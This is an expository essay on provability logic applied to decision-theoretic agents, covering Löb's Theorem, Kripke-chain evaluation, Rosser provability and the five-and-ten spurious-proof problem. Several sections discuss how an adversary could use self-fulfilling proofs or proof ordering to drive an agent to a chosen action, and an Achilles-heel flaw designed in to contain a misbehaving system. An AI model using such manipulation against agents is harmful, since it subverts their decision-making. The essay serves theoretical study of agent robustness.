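|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P ↔ □P | □P | true | true | true | true | true |
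| | P | true | true | true | true | true |
| P ↔ ¬□P | □P | true | false | false | false | false |
| | P | false | true | true | true | true |

For P ↔ □P, □P is true at world 0 whatever P is, so P is true there. That makes □P true at world 1, so P is true there too, and the same step repeats at every later world. A sentence that is true at every world is provable in PA, so P is provable, which is Löb's answer to Henkin's question. The truth of □P at world 0 rules out the other solution that the equation seems to allow, in which P is false and unprovable.

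For P ↔ ¬□P, the formula □P is again true at world 0, so P is false there. At every higher world, □P is false because P is false at world 0, so P is true. PA does not prove P, since P is not true at every world. But P stays true from world 1 onward, so it is actually true if PA is sound. ¬□⊥ has the same values at every world, as the fixed-point theorem requires.

A sentence can also be false without PA being able to refute it. Suppose P ↔ □¬P, so P is equivalent to "PA refutes P". P is true at world 0. At every higher world, □¬P is false because ¬P fails at world 0, so P is false too. The sequence settles on "false", but PA does not prove ¬P because ¬P is not true at every world. If P described an agent's action, the agent would not take the action, but PA could not prove this.

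With several equations, we fill in all the unknowns at world 0 before moving to world 1. Barasz and colleagues study a pair of players who each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other cooperates. Let p and q be the statements that the first and second player cooperate. Then p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. Both □p and □q are true at world 0, so p and q are true there, and by the same reasoning they are true at every other world. PA therefore proves that both players cooperate. Two members of the team wrote a program that checked the paper's results about such players.

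The calculation always ends. A boxed formula can change only once along the chain, from true to false, because if the formula inside the box is false at one world, the boxed formula is false at every higher world. If all the boxed formulas keep the same values from one world to the next, all other values stay the same too, and nothing changes afterwards. So an equation with k different boxed formulas, counting those inside other boxes, settles by world k. For several equations, k is the number of different boxed formulas in all of them. Each equation in the table has one boxed formula, and nothing changes after world 1.

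The method works only if the equations determine every unknown sentence. If a letter still stands for an unrelated claim, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, the chain alone is not enough to determine what PA proves.

### Why the method gives the right answer

The fixed-point theorem lets us replace the unknown P with a formula H that contains no letters, only ⊥, □ and the logical symbols. PA proves P ↔ H. H also satisfies the equation at every world, so it has the same values on the chain as P. We therefore only need to justify the method for formulas without letters.

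We first need to justify the claim that PA proves a formula without letters exactly when it is true at every world of the chain. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every world of every finite tree. On a tree, □A is true at a world if A is true at all the worlds beyond it on any branch. For formulas without letters, the branches make no difference, so checking a single chain is enough. To see why, define the rank of a world as the number of steps in the longest path leading onwards from it. Beyond a world of rank 3 there are worlds of ranks 0, 1 and 2, and no others, so a formula without letters has the same value there as at world 3 of the chain. In general, a world of rank n on a tree corresponds to world n on the chain. Barasz and colleagues refer to the correspondence between models of GL and chains as a folk theorem. The claim about PA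 then follows from Solovay's theorem, which implies that PA proves a formula without letters exactly when GL does.

We also need to know that the sequence settles on the actual truth value. This follows from a theorem about the form of the formulas, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts among the oldest results in provability logic. *On the nonexistence of certain normal forms in the logic of provability* (2014) states that every formula without letters is equivalent in GL to a combination, by "not", "and" and "or", of the iterated consistency statements ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on.

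On the chain, each of these consistency statements is false at first and then true at every higher world. If PA is sound, they are also all true in fact. PA does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA therefore does not prove □⊥, so □□⊥ is false, and so on. At a high enough world, then, every consistency statement in the combination has its actual truth value, and so do the combination and H. Since PA proves P ↔ H, the value P settles on is its actual truth value.

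No single world in the chain matches actual arithmetic. The sentences □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on are all false in arithmetic, but the one with n + 1 boxes is true at world n. So one has to look at where the sequence settles instead of picking a world.

An unsound proof system can make the method fail. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and let □ refer to proofs in T. T proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T is too, so T proves □⊥. On the chain, □⊥ is false from world 1 on, so the method would wrongly classify it as unprovable. Löb's Theorem still holds for T because T meets D1, D2 and D3, but Solovay's theorem does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition that excludes T, which requires that the system not prove any false claim that a number with some easily checked property exists. Anyone who gives an agent extra axioms should check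 this condition before using the chain to predict what the agent will do.

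## How an agent that obeys proofs about its actions is driven to any one of them

### Obeying a proof or defying it

An agent that searches for proofs may find a proof that it will take a certain action. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) asks whether AI systems at or above human ability (AGI and ASI) should be designed to take the action in this case or to be willing to defy the proof. Obeying seems safer. If the proof is valid, the agent will take the action anyway, and an agent that did something else would show that its own proof system is inconsistent.

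Casper argues that an agent that obeys proofs about its actions is easy to manipulate. Suppose the agent also formally understands that it obeys them. Then a proof that it will take action a implies that it takes a. By Löb's Theorem, there is a proof that it takes a, and once the agent has this proof, it takes a. Casper concludes that such proofs can make the agent take an "arbitrary action", such as picking up a five-dollar bill when it could have had a ten. An adversary could show the agent the proof, or the agent could find it unaided.

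In Casper's terms this is an Achilles heel, a flaw that rarely matters in ordinary use but causes predictably bad decisions in special situations. Casper thinks teaching is the most promising way to give a system this flaw, though the flaw might not last. Casper also thinks people might use the flaw to contain a system that misbehaves.

These proofs are valid, and their conclusions are true because the agent acts when it finds them, so "self-fulfilling" describes them better than Casper's term, "spurious". "Spurious" is more useful for a problem that affects agents that weigh payoffs, in which a valid proof shows that an action has a bad result, but this is true only because the agent does not take the action.

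Casper gives the argument as a short sketch. To find out what "arbitrary action" can mean, we need an actual program.

### The simplest proof-obeying agent

Let a and b be two different actions, and let A be this program:

```
if PA proves "A = a": return a
otherwise: return b
```

By quining, the program can contain the sentence A = a about itself. To carry out the first line, it searches for a proof of that sentence. An unlimited search that failed would never reach the second line. We can treat the agent as a formula to avoid this, as Barasz and colleagues do, but it makes no difference here because the search succeeds:

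1. Suppose, inside PA, that □(A = a). Some number then codes a proof of A = a.
2. According to the program's first line, the program then returns a.
3. So PA proves □(A = a) → A = a.
4. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves A = a.
5. The proof has a code number, so the search finds it and the agent does a.

Step 2 follows in PA from the program's source code, which makes the program return a once there is a proof, without assuming that PA's proofs are correct. There is no comparable fact to use for the conjecture about even numbers and primes.

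Casper's condition that the agent has a formal understanding of its own obedience corresponds to step 3. The agent must obey proofs, and PA must also be able to prove that it does, which requires the program's text or an adequate description of it.

The derivation does not use payoffs. If a is taking five dollars and b is taking ten, the agent takes five, and if a is burning both bills, it burns them. Even if the "otherwise" line carefully compared every available action, the agent would never reach it. A designer might add obedience to proofs as a harmless first check, to save the agent from deliberating about a question that logic has already settled, but the check would replace the deliberation completely.

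The program also returns a only if it finds a proof, so PA proves A = a ↔ □(A = a). The sentence A = a is therefore a Henkin sentence. Löb answered Henkin's question by showing that such sentences are provable, so the agent finds a proof of A = a and returns a.

*AI cooperation in practice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents nearly the same program as a puzzle. Program A checks every proof up to some enormous size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. A returns 1, but it is easy to think it returns 0 because there seems to be no way to prove that it returns 1. We know that if there is a proof that a program returns 1, then it does. But this holds for every program, so we can't seem to use it to prove anything about A in particular, and there seems to be nothing else to start from.

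The mistake is to confuse the truth of the implication with its provability. If PA is sound, □(A = 1) → A = 1 is true of every program, but PA can prove it only for some. For a program whose only line is "return 0", PA refutes A = 1, so the implication is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove A = 1. PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable, so it cannot prove the implication for this program. For the program in the puzzle, PA can prove the implication from the source code, so Löb's Theorem applies.

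A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* objected that the puzzle is ambiguous, since some ways of programming A output 1 and others output 0. For example, a programmer could add a filter that makes the checker ignore any proof whose last line is "A = 1". The program would then always return 0, and PA easily proves this. If PA is consistent, there is no proof of A = 1 for the filter to discard, so the filtered checker is right about every sentence. It is the programming counterpart of the doctored box in the simplified version of Kreisel's reply to Henkin. Testing the checker on individual sentences would never reveal an error, so someone would have to read how the program looks for proofs to tell that the agent lacks the weakness.

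An agent can have the same weakness even if its rule isn't to obey proofs. Suppose it does a if PA settles A = a, either by proving it or by refuting it. This agent would do a even if PA proved that it wouldn't. PA still proves □(A = a) → A = a, because proving A = a is one way to settle it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A = a, so the agent does a. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* states the general fact that every sentence that says PA can settle it is provable. The test of a design is therefore whether PA can use the program's definition to derive "A = a" from "there is a proof of A = a", whatever else the program does.

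### Why "any action" cannot mean "every action"

Casper's claim about an arbitrary action can be read in two ways. The first is that for each action, there is an agent that a self-fulfilling proof drives to take it. This is true, since a programmer can write any action in place of a in the program above. The second is that there is a single agent that such proofs could drive to take any of its available actions. Casper's talk of manipulation suggests the second reading, but the derivation cannot support it.

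Suppose PA proved the implication for two different actions of the same program:

□(A = a) → A = a and □(A = b) → A = b.

If PA proved "if PA proves A = a, then A = a" and the same implication for a different action b, then by Löb's Theorem it would prove both A = a and A = b. PA also proves that a program returns at most one output, so it would prove a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it therefore proves such an implication for at most one action of any given program, so no program provably obeys every proof about what it will do.

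The word "provably" is essential, because in a weaker sense every program obeys all such proofs. A sound PA never proves that a program will do something it does not do. For example, the program that only returns b never disobeys a proof that it returns a, because no such proof exists.

Casper addresses this difficulty in a footnote, arguing that exclusive actions cause no contradiction as long as the agent can derive that they are exclusive. The agent will then not obey any proof after the first, so Löb's argument no longer works for the other actions. Casper is right that there is no contradiction, but the explanation is wrong. PA can always prove that a program has at most one output, which is what would make the two conclusions contradictory. There is no contradiction because PA fails to prove the implication for at least one of the actions.

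What PA proves does not change while the agent runs, so the footnote is also wrong to treat the argument as if it worked for one proof and then stopped working. If the agent obeys only the first proof it finds, a proof of A = a might come too late, after a proof of A = b, or the other way round. Unless we know more about the program, the argument for a fails at the same step as the argument for b. For the simple derivation to work, the program has to favour one of the actions.

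### Asking about several actions in order

One way for a program to favour an action is to ask about it first:

```
if PA proves "A = a₁": return a₁
if PA proves "A = a₂": return a₂
otherwise: return b
```

The program first checks whether PA proves A = a₁ and, if so, returns a₁. PA can verify this from the source code, so it proves □(A = a₁) → A = a₁. By Löb's Theorem, PA then proves A = a₁, and the agent does a₁. For a₂, the source code supports only the weaker statement that if PA proves A = a₂, the program returns a₂ unless it has already returned a₁. If the programmer swaps the two checks, the agent does a₂ instead.

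The Kripke chain gives the same answer. The program corresponds to two equations:

A = a₁ ↔ □(A = a₁)

A = a₂ ↔ ¬□(A = a₁) ∧ □(A = a₂)

Swapping a₁ and a₂ in these gives the equations for the other order. The table shows the values for both programs.

| Program | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | All later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a₁ first | □(A = a₁) | true | true | true |
| | □(A = a₂) | true | false | false |
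| | A = a₁ | true | true | true |
| | A = a₂ | false | false | false |
| Asks about a₂ first | □(A = a₁) | true | false | false |
| | □(A = a₂) | true | true | true |
| | A = a₁ | false | false | false |
| | A = a₂ | true | true | true |

At world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the answer to both questions would be yes, and the program returns whichever action it asks about first. The sentence that it returns the other action is therefore false at world 0 and unprovable at every higher world. If the program asks about a₁ first, A = a₁ is true at every world, so PA proves it.

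World 0 also shows why PA can't prove □(A = a₂) → A = a₂ for this program. Everything PA proves is true at every world, but this implication is false at world 0, where □(A = a₂) is true and A = a₂ is false.

The wiki version of *AI cooperation in practice*, by the pseudonymous Cousin it, gives a longer example in JavaScript-like code. The program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Cousin it argues that the program returns 1.

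The number of actions makes no difference. An agent that asks about each of a hundred actions in turn takes the first one on the list, even if the order is arbitrary, such as alphabetical. The programmer could delete the other ninety-nine questions without changing what the agent does.

### Acting on the first proof found

Casper writes that once the agent arrives at one of these proofs, it commits to the corresponding action. This sounds less like a program with a fixed order of questions than like one that goes through all proofs and acts on whichever relevant one turns up first:

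```
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if n codes a PA proof of "A = x" for some action x: return x
```

Suppose a and b are the only actions. The derivation now goes differently:

1. Suppose, inside PA, that □(A = a). The search then ends, either at a proof of A = a or at an earlier proof of A = b.
2. If it ends at a proof of A = a, the program returns a.
3. If it ends at a proof of A = b, there are proofs of both A = a and A = b. Combining them gives a proof of a contradiction, so □⊥ holds.

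This shows that PA proves

□(A = a) → (A = a or □⊥).

The same argument works for b. Anyone who believes PA is consistent will drop "or □⊥". PA can't drop it in general, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency. If PA could drop it for both actions, PA would be inconsistent, as we saw above. So the simple argument fails, and we can't yet use Löb's Theorem to determine what the agent does.

Suppose PA proves □⊥ → A = a, so that if PA is inconsistent, a proof of A = a comes before any proof of A = b. Given □(A = a), either A = a or □⊥ holds, and both cases now lead to A = a. PA therefore proves □(A = a) → A = a, and by Löb's Theorem it proves A = a. Conversely, if PA proves A = a, it also proves □⊥ → A = a, because any implication with a provable conclusion is provable.

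So if PA is consistent, the agent does a exactly when PA proves □⊥ → A = a. Its action depends on what PA can prove about the order its proofs would come in if it were inconsistent. If PA can prove neither that a would come first nor that b would, it proves neither A = a nor A = b, so the search goes on forever and the agent never acts.

The Kripke chain does not help here. At world 0 both A = a and A = b have proofs, but the rules of the chain don't determine which proof has the smaller code number. One would need a richer language. As Sasaki and Ohama (2003), in *The provability logic R− introduced by Guaspari and Solovay*, explain, David Guaspari and Robert Solovay extended provability logic in 1979 with formulas such as □P ≺ □Q, meaning that P has a proof smaller than any proof of Q. In this notation the agent's equation is

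A = a ↔ □(A = a) ≺ □(A = b).

The order of proofs depends on choices that look irrelevant to the agent's behaviour, such as how the programmer assigned code numbers to symbols. Someone who supplies the proofs or sets their order may therefore be able to choose the agent's action.

### Henkin sentences for Rosser's kind of provability

Write □ᴿP for Rosser's variant of provability, which counts a proof of P only if no refutation comes first. Now consider an agent that looks for either a proof or a refutation of the claim that it returns 1:

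```
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if n codes a PA proof of "A = 1": return 1
    if n codes a PA proof of "not A = 1": return 0
```

This program returns 1 exactly when a proof of A = 1 comes before any refutation, so PA proves A = 1 ↔ □ᴿ(A = 1), where □ᴿ means "provable in Rosser's sense". Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, calls a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own Rosser provability a Rosser-type Henkin sentence.

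Löb showed that every ordinary Henkin sentence is provable. This fails for Rosser's box because, as Kurahashi points out, every sentence that PA proves or refutes is a Rosser-type Henkin sentence. For example, PA refutes 0 = 1, and the refutation has some code number n. PA can check each number below n and verify that none codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a larger code than the refutation, so PA refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1). Since PA refutes both 0 = 1 and □ᴿ(0 = 1), it proves that they are equivalent. It also proves that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to □ᴿ(1 + 1 = 2), because it proves both. Knowing that A = 1 is a Rosser-type Henkin sentence therefore doesn't tell us whether the agent returns 1 or 0.

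Löb's proof does not work for Rosser's box. PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, the version of its consistency that uses this box. D1 holds for the box, so if PA proves P, it also proves □ᴿP. If D2 and D3 held as well, the twelve-line proof would work with ⊥ as P, and PA would prove a contradiction. So at least one of D2 and D3 fails for any version of Rosser's box.

A third possibility is that a Rosser-type Henkin sentence is independent of PA, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes it. Kurahashi shows that whether independent ones exist depends on the formula used to express that a number codes a proof.

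For one choice of formula, Kurahashi shows that if PA proves □ᴿP → P, then PA either proves or refutes P, which is close to Löb's rule. If the agent above goes through proofs in the order this formula gives, PA proves or refutes A = 1, and so the agent always acts, though the theorem does not determine which number it returns.

Another choice gives an independent Rosser-type Henkin sentence. Kurahashi's example, S, is the negation of a sentence of the kind Rosser constructed, which loosely says "I am not provable in Rosser's sense". A program could search in the corresponding order for a proof or a refutation of S, and return 1 for a proof and 0 for a refutation. PA would prove that S is equivalent to "this program returns 1", so the program would in effect be searching for a proof or a refutation of a statement about its own output. Since PA neither proves nor refutes S, the program would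 never return anything.

The published version of this work, *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a sentence to be a Rosser-type Henkin sentence for some choice of formula. In his talk, Kurahashi states the condition for a sentence P asserting that a number with some checkable property exists. There must be a sentence Q of the same form such that PA proves that P and Q are not both true, and that P or Q is true if PA proves or refutes P. For the agent above, A = 1 meets this condition, with A = 0 as Q. The agent can't return both numbers, and if PA proves or refutes A = 1, the search ends and the agent returns one of them.

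*On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) derives a similar "Löb-like" rule for the particular formula it uses. Under this rule, no Rosser-type Henkin sentence is independent. The paper then cites Kurahashi's results to show that the rule fails for other standard formulas.

These theorems show that "it acts on the first proof it finds" is an incomplete description of an agent's design, but they don't identify which action a particular agent of this kind takes. Predicting that also requires knowing the order in which the agent finds proofs, and even then the action may be hard to work out.

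### Must the agent prove its own consistency?

Some readers have objected to Casper's argument on the grounds that, to use Löb's Theorem, the agent must prove that a proof of its action would be correct. This seems to them to amount to proving that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. One reader added that any system able to prove □P → P for every statement P is inconsistent.

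PA cannot prove □P → P for every P, as Gödel remarked in 1933. But the derivation for the simplest agent uses only the instance where P is A = a, which PA can prove from the first line of the program. The derivation does not rely on the assumption that PA's other proofs are correct.

The conclusion does not depend on consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including A = a, so the simplest agent would still find a proof and do a. Consistency matters for the claim that the agent cannot provably obey proofs of two exclusive actions.

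The objection does apply to the agent that acts on the first proof it finds. PA can derive only □(A = a) → (A = a or □⊥) from that agent's program, and removing "or □⊥" would in general require a proof that PA is consistent. PA+1 can remove it for both actions without contradicting itself, because □ refers to proofs in PA, so Löb's Theorem for PA+1 doesn't apply. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 instead, the same problem arises, because the remaining case is then that PA+1 is inconsistent.

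### Does a valid proof leave anything to choose?

Another reader questioned whether Casper's original question makes sense, because the agent never gets to choose whether to obey a valid proof. If the proof is valid, the agent will take the action. If the proof contains a mistake, it proves nothing and the agent can ignore it.

This is right about an agent that already has a valid proof. But the designer chooses the program, and the program determines which proofs exist. Change one letter in the simplest agent:

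```
if PA proves "A = a": return b
otherwise: return b
```

This program returns b whatever its search finds. PA proves A = b, and if PA is consistent it has no proof of A = a. The original program differs only in how it would respond to a proof of A = a, and it finds one because it would obey it. Casper makes the same point in another footnote. If an agent is committed to defying any such proof it finds, Löb's argument fails, so the agent never finds the proof and never contradicts its own logic.

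One might still say that an agent that proves what it will do has thereby decided to do it, and that nothing has gone wrong. The post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests something like this. An agent that models its own thinking well enough goes through the same thoughts as when it decides, so in the limit, predicting its action is equivalent to deciding on it.

That is reasonable when the prediction follows the agent's reasons. Suppose a program calculates the payoffs of two actions and returns the better one. PA can prove which action the program returns by following the calculation step by step, so the proof depends on the payoffs. The self-fulfilling proof uses only the line that makes the agent obey proofs, so it would be just as valid if a were the worst action available.

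## How an agent that compares payoffs comes to take the smaller one

In each design so far that has the weakness, the program has a rule for acting on proofs about its own action. Replacing that rule with one that looks only at payoffs is not enough to remove the weakness, because a rule for comparing payoffs can be equivalent to a rule of obeying such proofs.

### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem is the choice described earlier between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, in which the world program U pays whatever amount the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent a rule that looks cautious. It takes $5 only if it proves that $5 pays more, and otherwise it takes $10:

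```
if PA proves "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)"
   for some x and y with x > y: return 5
otherwise: return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for a proof for a limited time, whereas this version's choice depends on whether a proof exists at all. They report that their agent also takes the $5 if the search is long enough.

One would expect the agent to find no such proof and take $10, since the source code of U makes it plain that $10 pays more. But let S be the sentence

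(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

S has the form that the agent looks for, with x = 5 and y = 0. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose, inside PA, that □S.
2. The agent's first line then makes it return 5.
3. Since A = 5, the world program returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. Since A = 5, it is false that A = 10. An implication with a false first half is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
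5. So PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent therefore has its proof that $5 pays more, and it takes $5.

The proof of S is self-fulfilling, since it leads the agent to take $5. It is also spurious, since the claim about the $10 holds only because the agent takes $5.

### The same agent as before

Nothing in the program mentions a proof of A = 5, yet PA can show that the program obeys such proofs. If the agent takes $5, S is true, by steps 3 and 4. If it takes $10, then U = 10, so the second half of S is false and so is S. The agent always takes one bill or the other, so PA proves

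S ↔ A = 5.

Two other sentences would also make the agent take $5. One attributes $10 to the five-dollar bill and $0 to the ten-dollar bill, and the other attributes $10 and $5 to them. PA refutes both, because each has a false half whichever bill the agent takes. PA could prove them only if it were inconsistent, and then it would prove S too. So they make no difference, and the whole program comes down to

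A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5).

This is the equation of the simplest proof-obeying agent, with 5 as the action it obeys proofs about and 10 as the alternative. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reaches the same conclusion informally, saying that the agent's rule amounts to taking $5 if it can prove that it will. Stated this way, the rule is obviously bad, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it.

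The payoffs have not dropped out completely, though. The spurious proof needs a payoff below $5 to attribute to the ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent considers only the payoffs 5 and 10. The only sentence that would make it take $5 is then the one that attributes $10 to the five-dollar bill and $5 to the ten-dollar bill, which PA refutes. The Kripke chain shows the difference:

| Payoffs the agent considers | Formula | World 0 | World 1 | All later worlds |
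|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 10 | PA proves that $5 pays more | true | true | true |
| | A = 5 | true | true | true |
| 5 and 10 | PA proves that $5 pays more | true | false | false |
| | A = 5 | true | false | false |

With all three payoffs, the agent takes $5 at every world, so PA proves that it takes $5. Without the zero payoff, it takes $5 only at world 0, so it actually takes $10, although PA cannot prove this.

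So Löb's argument can drive an agent of this design away from its default only if the other action really pays more than the lowest payoff on the agent's list. The simplest proof-obeying agent had no such protection and could be made to burn both bills. The protection is weak, though, because a designer relying on it would have to leave out every payoff lower than the worse action's, which requires knowing that payoff before the agent has worked anything out.

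### Why more thinking does not correct the result

PA also proves the sentence that the designer had in mind,

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 10).

This doesn't contradict S. If taking $10 implies both a payoff of 10 and a payoff of 0, then the agent doesn't take $10, which is true.

Once PA has proved that the agent does not take $10, it can prove that taking $10 implies anything, including a payoff of a million dollars. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) gives the example that when an agent in a deterministic world takes one action, it is true, and usually provable, that Santa Claus appears if the agent takes another.

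These proofs in PA are valid, S is true, and the agent applies its rule correctly, so an agent that checked its work would find nothing to retract. Proving more theorems would not help either, because a new theorem does not cancel an old one. More time can even make the outcome worse, since an agent that stops searching before it finds a proof of S takes its default, $10, while one that searches longer finds the proof and takes the smaller payoff.

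Experience doesn't correct the mistake either. The agent expects $5 from the five-dollar bill and gets it. It never takes the ten-dollar bill, so it never tests its belief about that bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the general pattern, in which a false estimate of an action stops the agent from taking it, and this may remove the feedback that would have corrected the estimate.

### What "if I take $10, I get $0" means

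The arrow in A = 10 → U = 0 is material implication, a weak form of "if" that makes the whole statement true whenever its first half is false.

In ordinary speech, though, someone choosing between the bills who says "if I take $10, I get $0" is describing what would happen if they took the $10, whether or not they do. Philosophers call such a claim a counterfactual when its first half is false. This counterfactual is false because the world program pays 10 to an agent that returns 10. One can check this by replacing A with a program that always returns 10 and running U.

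The agent mistakenly uses the first kind of "if" as though it were the second. The two agree about the action the agent takes, but they can differ about any other action, and comparing payoffs requires considering at least one other action. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls the truth of the implication an accident here, since it doesn't come from any relationship between the world and agents that take the action in question.

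People can have equally strange thoughts about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that they will take the $10 and asks what would have to be true for them to take the $5. Perhaps they would have to be blind. The thought is absurd but harmless, because $5 still looks like the worse choice. The formal agent can instead know that it is taking the $5 and make an absurd prediction about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant think it would be hard for a human to end up in that position, and take this as a sign that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand.

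It is surprisingly difficult to say in general which implications an agent may rely on. Slepnev distinguishes "silly" ones from "serious" ones but admits that he cannot say exactly what the difference is. A reader of his post suggested two tests:

- An implication is silly if the most economical way to prove it is to refute its first half or prove its second half.
- An implication is serious if one can prove it without knowing anything about the agent's program.

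The second test works for the five-and-ten problem. PA can prove A = 10 → U = 10 from U alone, but it also needs the agent's program to prove A = 10 → U = 0. The replies raised a problem for each test. Someone can change the results of the first test by altering the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. The second test assumes the agent can tell which parts of the world's code are its own, but in general nobody has marked them.

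Theories of counterfactuals developed elsewhere may not help much. PA refutes A = 10, so supposing that the agent takes $10 means supposing something logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant say that this rules out most existing theories.

### Why anyone used implication in the first place

Benson-Tilsen agrees that replacing A with another program would evaluate the actions correctly. He uses the implication instead because he is interested in agents that can deduce that some other part of the world is a copy of themselves.

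Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's program, A, so the world program runs A once to decide whether to fill the second box and again to determine the payout.

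Someone who replaced only the second run would conclude that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, because the contents of the boxes would stay the same. The implication covers both runs. From the source code of the world, PA proves

A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000.

An agent that compares these two sentences takes one box and gets the million. Replacing both runs could give the same answer, but someone would first have to find every run. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a problem that lets us plug in different agents has already been divided into an agent and a world with a place for it, and that making this division takes most of the effort.

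This was the attraction of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In Dai's version, an agent considers each policy it could follow, works out what to expect given that its program follows that policy, and picks the best. Slepnev's version replaces these expectations with proofs. For each action a, the agent looks for a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u, then takes the action with the highest u.

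### How the problem came to light

Reasoning about an action one won't take caused problems before anyone used proofs for it. In a 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the philosopher Gary Drescher described an agent with numbered actions, each worth as much as its number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7, then considers action 6. It reasons that it always picks the best action, so if it picks action 6 when it could have had 7, action 6 must be worth at least 7, though it is actually worth 6. Drescher's agent overestimates the action it won't take, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem underestimates it. In both cases, a fact about the agent conflicts with the supposition that it takes the action.

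Slepnev's 2011 post already describes the self-fulfilling version. An agent that searches without a time limit might find a silly implication first, stop searching, and make the implication true by its decision. The post also gives a remedy, the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

The Löb argument came a few months later in *Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post from March 2012, which describes a program that can earn $1 or $10. If the program proves that it will take the $1, it can also prove that the other action pays nothing, and it then takes the $1. According to the post, a bad self-fulfilling prophecy is as consistent as a good one. But consistency shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and one reader doubted that a program would ever find a spurious proof before the natural one.

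Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, settled the matter that month with a complete program that goes wrong. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* presents the program and credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. One action yields 5 and any other yields 10. A separate program gives the agent a valid proof that the action that yields 5 is best, and Löb's Theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

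The problem had its present name by December 2013, when Fallenstein asked in a MIRI workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, why Slepnev's agents have the problem but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's do not. A Yudkowsky–Herreshoff agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the goal is to get at least $7. If the agent proves "if A = a, then the goal is achieved" and then takes action a, the condition A = a is true, so the agent achieves its goal as long as the proof system is sound. A spurious proof therefore cannot mislead the agent about the action it takes, and the agent never relies on a claim about any other action.

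Slepnev's agents do rely on such claims, because they have to compare actions to find the best one. Fallenstein concludes that a utility satisficer, an agent that accepts any payoff above a fixed level, avoids the problem. But the level has to be chosen well, because with a goal of at least $3, taking the five-dollar bill would count as a success.

### Was the agent built to fail?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another LessWrong post, objects to the step from □S to A = 5. On the more natural reading, the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two bills, whichever way it ranks them. PA can't in general show that no competing proof comes first, as with the earlier agent that acts on the first proof it finds. On the other reading, the agent ignores every proof except a proof of S. The step is then valid, but the agent's poor choice is unsurprising, because its designer has told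 it to look for a proof of one odd sentence and take $5 on finding it.

Demski and Garrabrant anticipate part of this and admit that they "slightly cheated". Their program treats the bills differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. They reply that the agent could instead accept any proof about the payoffs and take whichever bill the proof favours. Any search must go through the proofs in some order, and that order then determines which bill the agent takes.

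This reply is weaker than it may seem. The sentence that correctly assigns 5 and 10 to the two bills has an easy proof. If n is the code number of that proof, the even-handed agent never searches beyond n. PA can check each number below n, and if none of them codes a proof that favours $5, PA proves A = 10 and the agent takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the agent takes the $10 in this simple world if it tries short proofs first. Proofs are always searched in some order, but that order may favour the $10 bill.

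Benson-Tilsen writes out the Löb argument for an agent that evaluates both actions and marks two steps as not always available. In both, the agent goes from "there is a proof" to "I will find this proof". This requires it to know a good deal about its own search order, such as that any proof of A = 10 → U = 0 would come before a proof that gives $10 a different payoff. If the two steps were always available, the same method would also prove A = 10. Löb's Theorem alone therefore does not show that an even-handed agent fails, but such an agent isn't automatically safe, since spurious proofs can also be short.

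The objection is less convincing against Demski and Garrabrant's original agent. That agent accepts any proof that $5 pays more, whatever the amounts, and S is merely the statement of this kind that turns out to be provable. The original agent can also take $10, which the objector says an agent that looks only for S can never do. It takes $10 by default when there is no suitable proof, as when it considers only the payoffs 5 and 10.

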